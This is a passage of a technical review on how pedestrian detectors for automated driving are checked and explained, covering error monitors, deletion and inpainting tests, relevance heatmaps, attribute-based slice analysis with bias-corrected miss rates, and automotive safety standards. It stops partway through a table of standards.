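The sorting covers only what the detector reported. If the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, the second model has no crop to check for parts and raises no alarm. In *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, a plan for his doctoral research, Keser (2023) acknowledges that a checker of this kind can detect only false positives. He proposes building the check into the detector's own network as the next stage.

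Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would help in part, because the checker could then examine boxes that the detector normally discards. For instance, YOLOv12-S missed far fewer pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted every box. But a lower threshold would also let through a very large number of false boxes, and the checker would have to reject nearly all of them. The checker would still miss people for whom the detector produces no box at any threshold.

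A newer kind of monitor uses the detector's activations to predict missed objects. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) run a finished detector on labelled images and mark every frame in which it missed at least one object. They then average the activations of each of the backbone's four blocks over the whole frame, and train a small network to predict from the four averages which frames contain a miss. An attention mechanism, which weights its inputs according to their content, combines the blocks. Probes for body parts also use a detector's activations, but to predict attributes rather than errors.

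They tested it with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images. The table gives the area under the curve that plots errors caught against false alarms, the same measure Schwalbe and colleagues used for their body-part rule.

| Detector and images | Confidence scores only | Last block only | All four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
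| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

The new monitor ranks first in every comparison, but on BDD100K it is barely better than one that uses only the detector's confidence scores. At the threshold the researchers chose for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, it failed to flag only 3% of the frames with a miss. Its F1 score was 0.805, however, and flagging every frame would give about the same score if two thirds of the frames contained a miss. With DETR on KITTI, it failed to flag 21% of the frames with a miss, compared with 6% for the simpler monitor that uses only the last block. Some false alarms again came from gaps in the labels, such as distant vehicles that the detector correctly found but no annotator had boxed.

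A reviewer learns little from the monitor about why the detector failed, because it flags a whole frame without indicating where the missed object is, what kind it is or which of its parts are visible. Keser and Knoll report that the second block received the most weight on KITTI and the third on BDD100K, and treat this as a guide to where errors show up. However, Espinosa Zarlenga cites strong evidence that attention weights do not generally reflect how a model reaches its decision. As with probes, engineers have to retrain the monitor after every update to the detector.

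The monitor is mainly useful in the vehicle, but reviewers could also run it before release on unlabelled test-drive recordings to choose which frames to send to annotators.

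## Detectors that rely on an object's surroundings

A reviewer who suspects that a detector finds pedestrians by the pavement beneath them can change the pavement and run the detector again. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured this kind of dependence by deleting one object at a time from everyday photographs, including street scenes, and recording how a model's output changed for everything else. They tested a classifier, which lists the kinds of object in a photograph, and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. Neither draws boxes around objects as a detector does, but a detector can learn the same associations between an object and its context (the rest of the picture).

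### Deleting one object at a time

To delete an object, the researchers cut out the area inside the annotator's outline, plus a small margin, and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. They did not delete objects that covered 30% or more of the image, because the second network would have had to generate too much of the scene.

The classifier test compares edited versions of the same photograph. For example, one version removes only the keyboard and another removes only the monitors. The "keyboard" score should be higher in the version with the keyboard, but in one photograph it was 4.67 without the keyboard and 1.99 with it. Across 80 kinds of object, the classifier got the order wrong in 34% of cases. A single wrong comparison counts as a failure, so photographs with many objects have more chances to fail. The figure was 24% when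 the researchers averaged the scores of all the versions that kept the object.

Ordinary test results did not reveal this. Average precision for computer mice was 0.88, yet the classifier got the order wrong for them more than 90% of the time. Low resolution may be part of the cause, because a mouse in a 256 × 256 pixel image can be so small that the desk around it is the best evidence available.

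For the segmentation model, Shetty and colleagues counted how often deleting one category affected another:

AR(road, car) = images where deleting a car changes the road's IoU by at least α / images with both

The IoU here compares the pixels that the model labels "road" with those the annotator labelled "road", and α is a fixed threshold. Deleting a car affected the road in 21% of cases and the pavement in 22%. In one example, the model labelled part of the road as pavement after the car was deleted. These percentages include cases where the labelling improved, so they are not error rates, but the researchers warn that such a dependence could be catastrophic in a self-driving car.

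They also compared unedited photographs with and without cars. The table gives the IoU for the original model and one retrained on additional images with objects deleted.

| Photographs | Road, original | Road, retrained | Pavement, original | Pavement, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cars (258) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Without cars (149) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

With retraining, deleting another object affected detection of the road in 9% of cases instead of 21%, and detection of the pavement in 14% instead of 22%. But retraining closed only about a fifth of the gap in performance between photographs with and without cars for roads, and less than a third for pavements. Photographs without cars may also be harder for other reasons, such as unmarked lanes without kerbs.

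The choice of objects to delete also mattered. Deleting objects at random lowered the average IoU over all categories from 0.377 to 0.320, because removing large objects such as beds and sofas badly damaged the images. Deleting mainly objects from categories that the model already handled well raised the average slightly, from 0.377 to 0.385.

### Tracing a detection to individual channels

Deleting objects can expose a dependence on context, but it doesn't identify the part of the network responsible. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, looked for it in two segmentation models and two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. Their method, L-CRP, starts from the class score of one detected box and works backwards through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's share of the score,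 called its relevance, among the units that feed into it:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and two units contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 4 and 2.

The researchers treat each channel, the grid of activations that one filter produces, as a separate concept. They add up the relevance across the grid to get the channel's contribution to the detection. They then trace the relevance back from that channel alone to produce a heatmap of the pixels behind its contribution. Unlike a probe, this method requires no attribute labels, but a person has to name each channel by looking at the images in which it was most relevant.

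Relevance also distinguishes the features a network uses from those it only detects. In a photograph of a horse and rider, channels that respond to the rider may be highly active without contributing to the output "horse". Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels one after another and found that the output generally changed more when they started with the most relevant channels than when they started with the most active ones.

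A context score measures how much a channel relies on an object's surroundings. It is the share of the channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object. YOLOv6 detected "person" partly through channels for kites, horses, beaches and surfboards in splashing water. The score has to be computed separately for each class because one channel can serve several purposes. For example, a channel for wave-like textures responded to the water around boats, but also to birds' feathers and the blankets on beds.

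For detectors, "outside the object" means outside the annotator's box. The pavement between a walking person's feet is inside the box, so it counts as part of the person. A detector with a low context score may still depend on that pavement.

As a check, the researchers covered the backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. Relevance generally changed more in channels with high context scores. The correlation was 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6, but only 0.55 for the segmentation model, the only one trained on street scenes. Because the check measured relevance, it does not show whether the models would still detect the objects with the backgrounds covered.

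Two further experiments tested that. Channels for dogs contributed to frisbee detections, and when the researchers inpainted the dog in one photograph, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee. They then switched off three dog channels while using unaltered photographs. The frisbee's logit (the class score before its conversion to a probability) fell by about 6% in images with a dog and hardly changed in images without one. That fall is small. If the logit were 3, the confidence would drop only from 0.953 to 0.944. The three channels may carry only part of the dog's influence, or removing the dog may have altered something else in that one photograph, such as the frisbee's edge.

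The effect was stronger for surfboards. In the training data, 97% of images with a surfboard also contained a person, but only 5% of images with a person contained a surfboard. Switching off person channels lowered surfboard scores more than switching off surfboard channels lowered person scores. In some photographs, switching off three of the layer's 512 channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. Reviewers can count such pairings in a driving dataset before running any tests. If nearly all the cyclists in it ride beside parked cars, reviewers could start by deleting the parked cars.

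### Testing a pedestrian detector step by step

In the invented test set described earlier, the detector found 80 people on the pavement whose legs the network had not recognised. To find out whether the detector relied on the pavement, the reviewer copies one of these images several times and makes a single change to each copy. The reviewer then runs the detector on every copy and records the highest confidence among the "pedestrian" boxes that overlap the original box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The scores below are also invented.

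| Image | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | |
| Pavement replaced by road surface | 0.38 | −0.53 |
| Pavement replaced by different paving | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Legs painted out | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| Equal area of torso painted out | 0.62 | −0.29 |
| Person deleted, pavement kept | 0.22 | −0.69 |

The different paving controls for the editing itself, which lowers confidence by only 0.03, so most of the 0.53 drop must come from the change from pavement to road. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss this pedestrian on the road. The legs matter much less than an equal area of torso. Pavement alone does not produce a false positive, so detection seems to require both the upper body and the pavement.

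One image could be an exception, so the reviewer repeats the test on all 80. Suppose the road surface makes the detector lose 46 people and the different paving makes it lose 3, a net effect of 43. In the earlier table, the detection rate for people with unrecognised legs was 63 percentage points lower on the carriageway than on the pavement. Losing 43 of the 100 such people on the pavement would explain about two thirds of that gap. Distance, lighting or something else would have to explain the rest.

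For each lost person, the reviewer should also record whether the detector still produces a box that scores below the threshold, which a lower threshold could recover, or no overlapping box at all. Zlotnikov and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark to separate these two failures by changing the context while keeping the object the same. They argue that earlier benchmarks changed the object's appearance and the scene together, which made the effect of context hard to isolate.

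### When the edit causes the change

A detector may respond to a flaw in the edited image instead of the missing pavement. Shetty and colleagues argue that this does not explain their results, because general inpainting flaws should have affected every other category, but most deletions left most of them unaffected. That argument is less convincing for flaws specific to one kind of object, such as the shadow that a deleted car leaves on the road.

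Recent projects use newer image generators to apply the same idea to models that control the whole driving task. *What Do They See?* (2026) produces one edited image for each object in a driving scene, with only that object removed. It fills the gap with realistic inpainting because a black patch is unlike anything in the training images, and the model may react to the patch itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) makes at most one change per image, such as turning a green light red or removing a stop sign, and checks whether features inside the driving model respond.

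In *TrafficImag* (2026), the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of attempts to remove a vehicle but only 76.7% of attempts to insert one. An inserted vehicle needs the right lane, direction, size, lighting and contact with the ground. This is a reason to test pedestrian detection by changing the ground around a real person rather than inserting an artificial person into a road scene.

Some editing errors are easy to overlook, such as a small change to another car, so two people inspected every edited image for *SparseWAM* (2026). They checked that the edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the camera's viewpoint had not changed, and that the result looked real. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates part of this check by outlining the area to be edited and requiring enough change inside it and little outside.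 Neither check replaces the control edit, because a flaw too faint for a person to notice can still affect a network. The reviewer should also report how many edits failed, since edits to crowded or dark scenes may fail most often and leave those scenes out of the test.

### Context that a detector should use

Some dependence on context is reasonable. In the segmentation study, deleting a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the model relabelled the pot as a bin. Shetty and colleagues consider this harmless, since an empty pot does look more like a bin. People also use context to recognise objects in blurred or tiny pictures. The researchers want a model that uses context when it helps but still recognises an object without it.

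The pedestrian's size and clarity can help a reviewer decide when a detector may reasonably rely on the surroundings. If a figure is 20 pixels high at dusk, the pavement is useful evidence, and a lower score without it is understandable. If the figure is 200 pixels high and in full view, the detector should report it on any surface. A reviewer can turn this into a requirement, for example that changing the ground must not make the detector lose any clearly visible pedestrian above a stated size. The opposite test, which keeps the surroundings but has no person, needs its own limit on false positives because they can make the car brake unnecessarily.

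### What heatmaps add to attributes

A heatmap can suggest what a reviewer should edit, including a cue that nobody thought to put on the list of attributes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which makes heatmaps for any detector without access to its inner layers. It hides random parts of the image many times, runs the detector each time, and measures how closely the new boxes match the original one in position and class. A pixel is important if the match tends to be good when that pixel is visible. For example, if the match averages 0.8 when the head is visible and 0.5 when a patch of sky is visible, the head appears brighter than the sky. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that RISE, the predecessor of D-RISE for classifiers, relies on a limited sample of random masks,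 so its importance values are estimates.

AIthena, a European Union research project on explainable AI for driving, extended D-RISE to detectors that combine several cameras. Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues (2025) report in *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* that the University of Wuppertal applied the extended method to PETR, a detector that locates objects in three dimensions. The project found the explanations promising and in line with expert reasoning, but the maps were slow to produce and were influenced by the background, whether or not the background was relevant to the prediction.

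That second weakness matters most in a search for shortcuts. If a patch of pavement is bright on the map, the detector may depend on the pavement, or the brightness may be a side effect of the random masks, and the map alone is not enough to tell which. The Wuppertal team also built an online demonstrator in which users can test this directly by covering parts of an image or drawing new objects and watching the predictions change.

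Dreyer and colleagues point out that heatmaps of detectors often just resemble the predicted box or outline, which the reviewer already knows. Like the traffic sign heatmaps, they show where a cue is but not what it is. An attribute such as "leg" names the suspected cue, so a reviewer can count it across thousands of images and then edit it. But attributes cover only what someone chose to label. Heatmaps are therefore more useful for finding suspected cues, and attributes for checking how common those cues are.

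### Whether a heatmap reflects the model

A heatmap can look convincing even when it has little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and making the map again. In a model that computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a map based on how strongly each input affects f depends on w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the map. If a method's map stays nearly the same, it must come mainly from the image, for instance from the edges of objects. Such a map cannot reveal a shortcut because it would look the same for a detector without one.

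*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied this test to detectors, along with one that compares a normal model with a model trained on shuffled labels. It notes that many heatmap methods had failed such tests on classifiers. By contrast, *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) reports that the maps from its own method, VX-CODE, change when the weights are randomised in DETR, one of the detectors in Keser and Knoll's study. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

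A stricter test deletes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how quickly detection gets worse. In AIthena, RWTH Aachen University used this test on heatmaps made from the attention weights of a detector that combines cameras with lidar, a laser scanner. Making these maps took much less computation than tracing gradients back through the network. In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) report that such maps did better in deletion tests than the comparison methods. They also displayed the maps live in a research vehicle, but its detector used only lidar, so the demonstration did not include camera heatmaps.

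Removing most of a pedestrian will make almost any detector miss the person, so a map that simply fills the box could score well on a deletion test. Deletion tests also create unnatural images. *Explainable AI for object detection from autonomous vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) identifies the lack of standard ways to validate explanations as a continuing problem, which makes it hard to compare results between manufacturers.

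### Heatmap statistics and planning errors

Heatmaps may also help reviewers choose which scenes to examine. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a heatmap's shape is related to driving errors in three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which take images from six cameras and output a path for the car. To make each heatmap, the study searches for image regions that are enough to reproduce the planned path and whose removal changes it.

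They reduced each heatmap to three numbers. Entropy measures how widely the importance is spread over all six images:

H = −Σ p log p

p is each pixel's share of the total importance. H is log 4, or about 1.39, when four pixels share the importance equally, and 0 when one pixel has all of it. The other two numbers measure the spread within each camera's image and how unevenly the importance is divided among the cameras. The researchers expected more errors when a planner depended heavily on a small area or a single camera.

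On 150 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, the three numbers together had a rank correlation of about 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement) with the distance between the planned and recorded paths. They predicted whether the planned path would hit something with an area under the curve of 0.77 (0.5 is guessing). Three measures of the number and position of objects in view reached only 0.55 to 0.64, so the heatmaps reflected more than how crowded the scene was. On scenes left out of the fitting, the areas were similar, at 0.76 to 0.78. With heatmaps from the random-mask method RISE, the areas fell to between 0.64 and 0.73.

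The heatmap numbers would be somewhat useful for sorting test scenes. When Yang and colleagues selected the 10% of held-out samples with the highest predicted risk, they found 40% to 42% of the samples with the largest path errors, compared with 10% by chance. About six in ten of the selected samples were not among the worst. The most informative number differed between planners, so a reviewer would have to refit the prediction for each system. For UniAD, the car's own speed correlated more strongly with path error (0.40) than the three heatmap numbers combined (0.30). Each heatmap took about 3 to 21 minutes, which is too slow for use while driving.

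The three numbers measure how concentrated the importance is, not what it falls on, so none of them identifies a shortcut. A planner that depends on a pedestrian could have the same entropy as one that depends on an equally small patch of pavement.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the numbers or the 0.77 as a safety certification. A normal result does not rule out unreliable use of the images. Their tests also used recorded drives, in which a planner's decisions cannot affect what happens next. They recommend separate safety validation, including closed-loop tests, in which those decisions can.

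## Sorting a detector's misses by attribute

Reviewers can use attributes to find out which pedestrians a detector misses most often, whereas editing images tests one suspected cue at a time. They tag each annotated pedestrian in the test data with attributes such as "child", "dark clothing" or "partly hidden", group pedestrians with the same tags into slices, and compare each slice's miss rate with the average. Because the tags are attached to the annotators' boxes, they cover the people the detector missed, and the method works for any detector, even one without an attribute head.

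A weak slice shows where a detector fails, but a reviewer can only infer which features the detector relies on. If it misses 20% of people in dark clothing and 6% of everyone else, it may depend on the contrast between clothes and road, or equally on faces, which are harder to see at night, if most of the people in dark clothing were photographed then. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) criticises existing slice methods because their explanations are usually disconnected from how the model reaches its predictions. Its method avoids this by using concept bottleneck models, but with an ordinary detector the reviewer still has to edit the images to test an explanation.

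### Tags from an image-text model

Tagging thousands of pedestrians by hand is expensive. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP instead. CLIP is a model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors, with a picture's vector close to that of a phrase that describes it. They cut each pedestrian out of the image and had CLIP choose between two tags for each attribute, such as "young" and "adult". CLIP tagged age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, plus "construction worker" for railway scenes. Box size and, in one dataset, occlusion came from the existing annotations.

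The analysis excludes small pedestrians, partly because neither CLIP nor a person can tag them reliably. Small size is also so strongly correlated with poor detection that it would have dominated the search for weak slices.

People then checked 60 crops for each tag. For some of the tags, the table gives the share of tagged crops that really had the attribute.

| Tag | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 (railway scenes) |
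|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Young | 69% | 56% | 42% |
| Female | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| Dark skin | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| Dark clothing | 76% | 65% | 82% |
| Not blurry | 48% | 95% | 84% |

### How wrong tags shrink a gap

Wrong tags mix the groups being compared, which makes their miss rates look more alike. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 children and 9,000 adults, and the detector misses 20% of the children and 5% of the adults. The tagging model labels 10% of the children as adults and 10% of the adults as children.

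| Tag | Children | Adults | Missed | Observed miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Child" | 900 | 900 | 180 + 45 = 225 | 12.5% |
| "Adult" | 100 | 8,100 | 20 + 405 = 425 | 5.2% |

The tagging errors shrink the measured gap to about 7 percentage points, from a true gap of 15. Most of this shrinkage comes from adults tagged as children, who make up half of the "child" slice because adults far outnumber children. With 5,000 children and 5,000 adults, the same tagging errors would leave a gap of 12 points. Wrong tags therefore distort the results most for rare groups, which are often the most important ones in a safety review.

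Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this effect with a formula. Let m₁ and m₀ be the observed miss rates with and without the tag, q₁ the share of tagged people who have the attribute, and q₀ the share of untagged people who lack it. Then

true miss rate = (m₁ × q₀ − m₀ × (1 − q₁)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the example, q₁ is 0.5 and q₀ is 0.988, so the formula gives (0.125 × 0.988 − 0.052 × 0.5)/0.488, which is the correct 20%. If q₁ + q₀ is close to 1, the tags hardly separate the groups, and the researchers discard the slice. An estimate of q₁ from 60 crops can easily be off by 6 percentage points. With an estimate of 0.44 or 0.56, the result would be 22% or 18%.

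The formula assumes that the tagging model and the detector fail independently, but both may fail on the same dark or awkward crops. Suppose the detector still misses 200 of the 1,000 children, but 60 of those 200 are among the 100 children with the wrong tag. The formula then gives 15% instead of the true 20%. The researchers derived extra terms for this case but left them out of the search because estimating them takes a lot of human work.

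Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on 202,599 celebrity portraits that already had attribute labels. The model under test, an image classifier, should have output "person" for every portrait but often output "artifact" when someone wore a hat. For women in hats, its true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP tags alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For beardless people in hats, the corrected estimate was 69%, above the true rate of 51%. The researchers argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it.

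### The weak slices they found

A search program called SliceLine then tried every tag and every pair of tags. It ranks slices by

score = 0.95 × (e_S − e)/e − 0.05 × (N − n)/n

where e_S is the slice's error rate, e the average, n the number of pedestrians in the slice and N the number in the whole set. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. In most of the tests, a slice also needed an error rate at least 1.5 times the average.

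The researchers applied the method to one detector, Faster R-CNN, and two models that label pixels, SETR and Panoptic-FCN. They counted a pedestrian as missed if the prediction overlapped too little with the annotation. The table shows some of the five weakest slices for each model. The average rates are derived from the published differences.

| Model and images | Slice | Pedestrians | Corrected miss rate | Average |
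|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Not blurry, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | Dark skin, adult | 690 | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | Dark skin | 997 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | Young | 541 | 86.6% | 64.4% |
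| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% | 64.4% |

The BDD100K results are the least convincing. All five of the detector's weakest slices include "not blurry", although pedestrians should be easier to detect in sharp images. Only 48% of the crops tagged "not blurry" were sharp, and 71% of those tagged "blurry" were blurred, so q₁ + q₀ − 1 is 0.19, and the correction multiplies the observed gap between the two tags by about 5. A 6-point error in either percentage would change that factor to 4 or nearly 8. Partly hidden people and people in dark clothing may well be harder for this detector, but the role of blur is doubtful.

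The railway model's 100% miss rate also looks like a product of the correction. The paper lists this slice as 46 points worse than average, which would make its miss rate about 110%. Presumably the formula gave this impossible value and the program capped it at 100%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested SETR on the Cityscapes training images as well as the validation images because the dataset is small. SETR had been trained on Cityscapes, so its average miss rate of 1.5% is probably lower than it would be on new streets, and the gaps between slices might change too.

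### Size, occlusion, contrast and crowding

Many of the attributes that make a pedestrian hard to detect describe the view rather than the person. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a master's thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, compared 21 such factors on six detectors, using computer-generated street scenes and a smaller set of real ones. Smajić judged from graphs that 16 of them limited detection, including the height of the box around the person, how much of the person is hidden, and crowding. His two contrast measures were not among the 16, even though one compared the person with the background. But the strength of the edges along the person's outline was among the four worst factors, so a reviewer who tags only "low contrast" could miss this weakness.

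An attribute's miss rate is better evidence of a weakness than its number of misses, which also depends on how common the attribute is. In *Repulsion Loss* (2017), partly hidden people made up about 60% of a detector's misses, and nearly 60% of those missed people overlapped with another pedestrian. The first share would be unremarkable if 60% of all the pedestrians were partly hidden. The miss rate was 18.6% for partly hidden people and 14.6% for everyone in the standard test subset, which leaves out small and heavily hidden pedestrians.

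Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted pedestrians by posture as well as by hidden joints. On average, the eight detectors missed people with straight, closed legs 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent or parted legs. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind and 3.0 points more often than people facing the car. The detectors may look for the outline of a stride, or they may miss people with closed legs because those people are often standing still, perhaps in a group at a crossing where others partly hide them.

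With nearly 200,000 pedestrians, even a trivial gap passes a test of statistical significance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which does not depend on the number of pedestrians:

h = 2 × (arcsin √m₁ − arcsin √m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the two miss rates. A gap of 5 percentage points gives an h of 0.29 when the rates are 1% and 6%, but only 0.10 when they are 45% and 50%, because the same gap is a much larger relative change near zero. The average h was 0.55 for a hidden left ankle and 0.16 for closed legs, so occlusion mattered far more than posture.

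Engineers also need to know which misses are dangerous. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) sort pedestrians by whether they are hidden by objects, other people or both, and divide the clearly visible ones into foreground and background. The boundary is 22 metres, which they calculate is the stopping distance of a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in Cityscapes images. They show that the subset researchers usually use to compare detectors can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car.

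### Differences between groups of people

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. Two annotators independently labelled ages and genders by hand, and their labels agreed closely. On average, the detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap was 1.19 points between women and men and 0.44 points between people with dark and light skin. At night, the detectors missed noticeably more women than men.

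The age gap may be because the detectors have learned adult proportions, or because children appear smaller in the image. A child 1.1 metres tall and 20 metres away is as tall in pixels as a 1.7-metre adult 31 metres away. The child is in danger whichever the cause, but a higher-resolution camera may help if the cause is size, and more training images of children may help if it is appearance. Comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels would help to separate the two causes.

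The small gap for skin tone contrasts with the Cityscapes result, where the corrected miss rate for dark skin was four times the average. Both could be right, since the models and images differ. But Li and colleagues found so few people with dark skin among their Cityscapes pedestrians that they decided not to label skin tone, while Gannamaneni and colleagues' dark-skin slice contains 13% of the pedestrians they tested. CLIP's "dark skin" tag was right only 55% of the time on these rather grey images, so the slice may partly consist of people in shadow.

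### Attributes that occur together

When two attributes tend to occur together, a slice defined by one may be weak because of the other. In an invented test set, the detector misses 30% of pedestrians at night and 5% by day, whatever they wear:

| Clothing | At night | By day | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 600 | 400 | 180 + 20 = 200 | 20% |
| Bright | 200 | 800 | 60 + 40 = 100 | 10% |

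Comparing dark and bright clothing separately by night and by day shows that dark clothing has no effect on the miss rate, although it appears to double the rate when night and day are pooled. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, an article from the same research group as the 2025 study, warns that a weak result for one attribute may come from several attributes acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

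In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), many of the pedestrians a detector missed were small, but small pedestrians were often blurred or low in contrast too. The researchers measured all three properties and compared each with the detector's scores. They concluded that size was the main cause, because real pedestrians and false positives were hard to tell apart mainly at small sizes, while blur and contrast made little difference.

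When Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept only the taller pedestrians, the posture gaps changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. This makes size an unlikely explanation, but crowding or lighting could still account for some of the gaps. Reviewers can run this check only for attributes they have tagged, which is one reason to follow up a weak slice with edited images.

### Small slices and false alarms

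Separating the effects of attributes requires sorting pedestrians by combinations of them, and each added attribute leaves fewer examples per combination. Nine attributes with two values each give 512 combinations, so 10,000 pedestrians would average about 20 per combination. If the detector misses 2 of 20, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

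*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) proposes generating images of rare combinations and testing a selection of them. Gannamaneni and colleagues object that generated images may introduce their own domain shift. They avoid the smallest slices by combining at most two attributes and requiring each slice to contain at least 1% of the pedestrians.

Two-way combinations still produce many comparisons. Nine two-valued attributes give 18 slices with one tag and 144 with two, or 162 in total. If a detector had no weak slices and a reviewer tested all 162 at the usual 5% significance level, about 8 would look weak by chance. Dividing the 5% by 162 makes such false alarms rare but hides moderate weaknesses in small slices. Another option is to search for weak slices in one half of the test set and count only those that are also weak in the other half.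 The two halves should come from different drives, because neighbouring video frames show the same people.

Small slices can exceed SliceLine's cutoff of 1.5 times the average miss rate by chance, so the cutoff can't replace such a check. On BDD100K, a slice of 23 pedestrians would exceed it with two misses, which would happen by chance more than a third of the time. The size penalty keeps most such small slices out of the top ranks, since a slice with 1% of the pedestrians needs a miss rate more than six times the average to score above zero. The published slices are much larger, so wrong tags are a greater concern for them than chance.

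### Weaknesses outside the list

A search through predefined attributes cannot find a weakness that nobody listed. Other methods group images by their activations or CLIP vectors and look for groups with many errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried three of them on the celebrity portraits. The weakest group from one method, DOMINO, contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, but an engineer could not tell which images to collect from descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". Another method correctly described its group as people wearing hats, but missed the second attribute that made some of them even harder to classify.

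*GH-ESD* (2025) points out that a detector's failures also often depend on how objects relate to one another and to the scene. No combination of clothing, age and blur describes a pedestrian between two parked cars, for example. The method generates hypotheses about such failures, tied to particular regions of the image, and then tests them statistically. Slice analysis by attribute also reveals little about false positives. If the detector marks a tree trunk as a pedestrian, that box has no annotated pedestrian to take attributes from, so the reviewer would need tags for almost everything else that can appear in a street.

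## What safety standards and approval rules ask of a learned detector

An attribute review can show that a detector misses more people when their legs are out of sight, but not whether that makes the car too dangerous to sell. Manufacturers use safety standards to help judge that, and public authorities decide what manufacturers must prove.

### Faults, and failures without a fault

The oldest of these standards, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could prevent the harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. A common situation with life-threatening injuries is rated D if the driver can hardly prevent the harm, and B if the driver can prevent it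 easily. Hazards with low ratings are classed as "quality management" (QM) and need only ordinary quality control.

A detector can miss a pedestrian in a grey coat even when the camera, the chip and the program all work as designed, because the network has learned too little about grey coats. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such failures, along with foreseeable misuse.

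Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that a hazard with a low rating under ISO 26262 can still need assessment under ISO 21448. These engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly reports such a road, the system may switch on and the driver may let go. The hazard was rated QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car, but the same severity and controllability required a further risk assessment under ISO 21448. The engineers assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it, so their example shows that the two analyses can lead to different conclusions but does not show how dangerous such a system is.

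Attribute results fit most naturally under ISO 21448, because they help to find the conditions in which a working detector fails. Three newer documents offer other places for them:

| Document | Subject | Possible use of attribute results |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Comparing the trained network with its intended design |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Insufficient performance without a fault, and foreseeable misuse | Finding conditions in which the detector fails |
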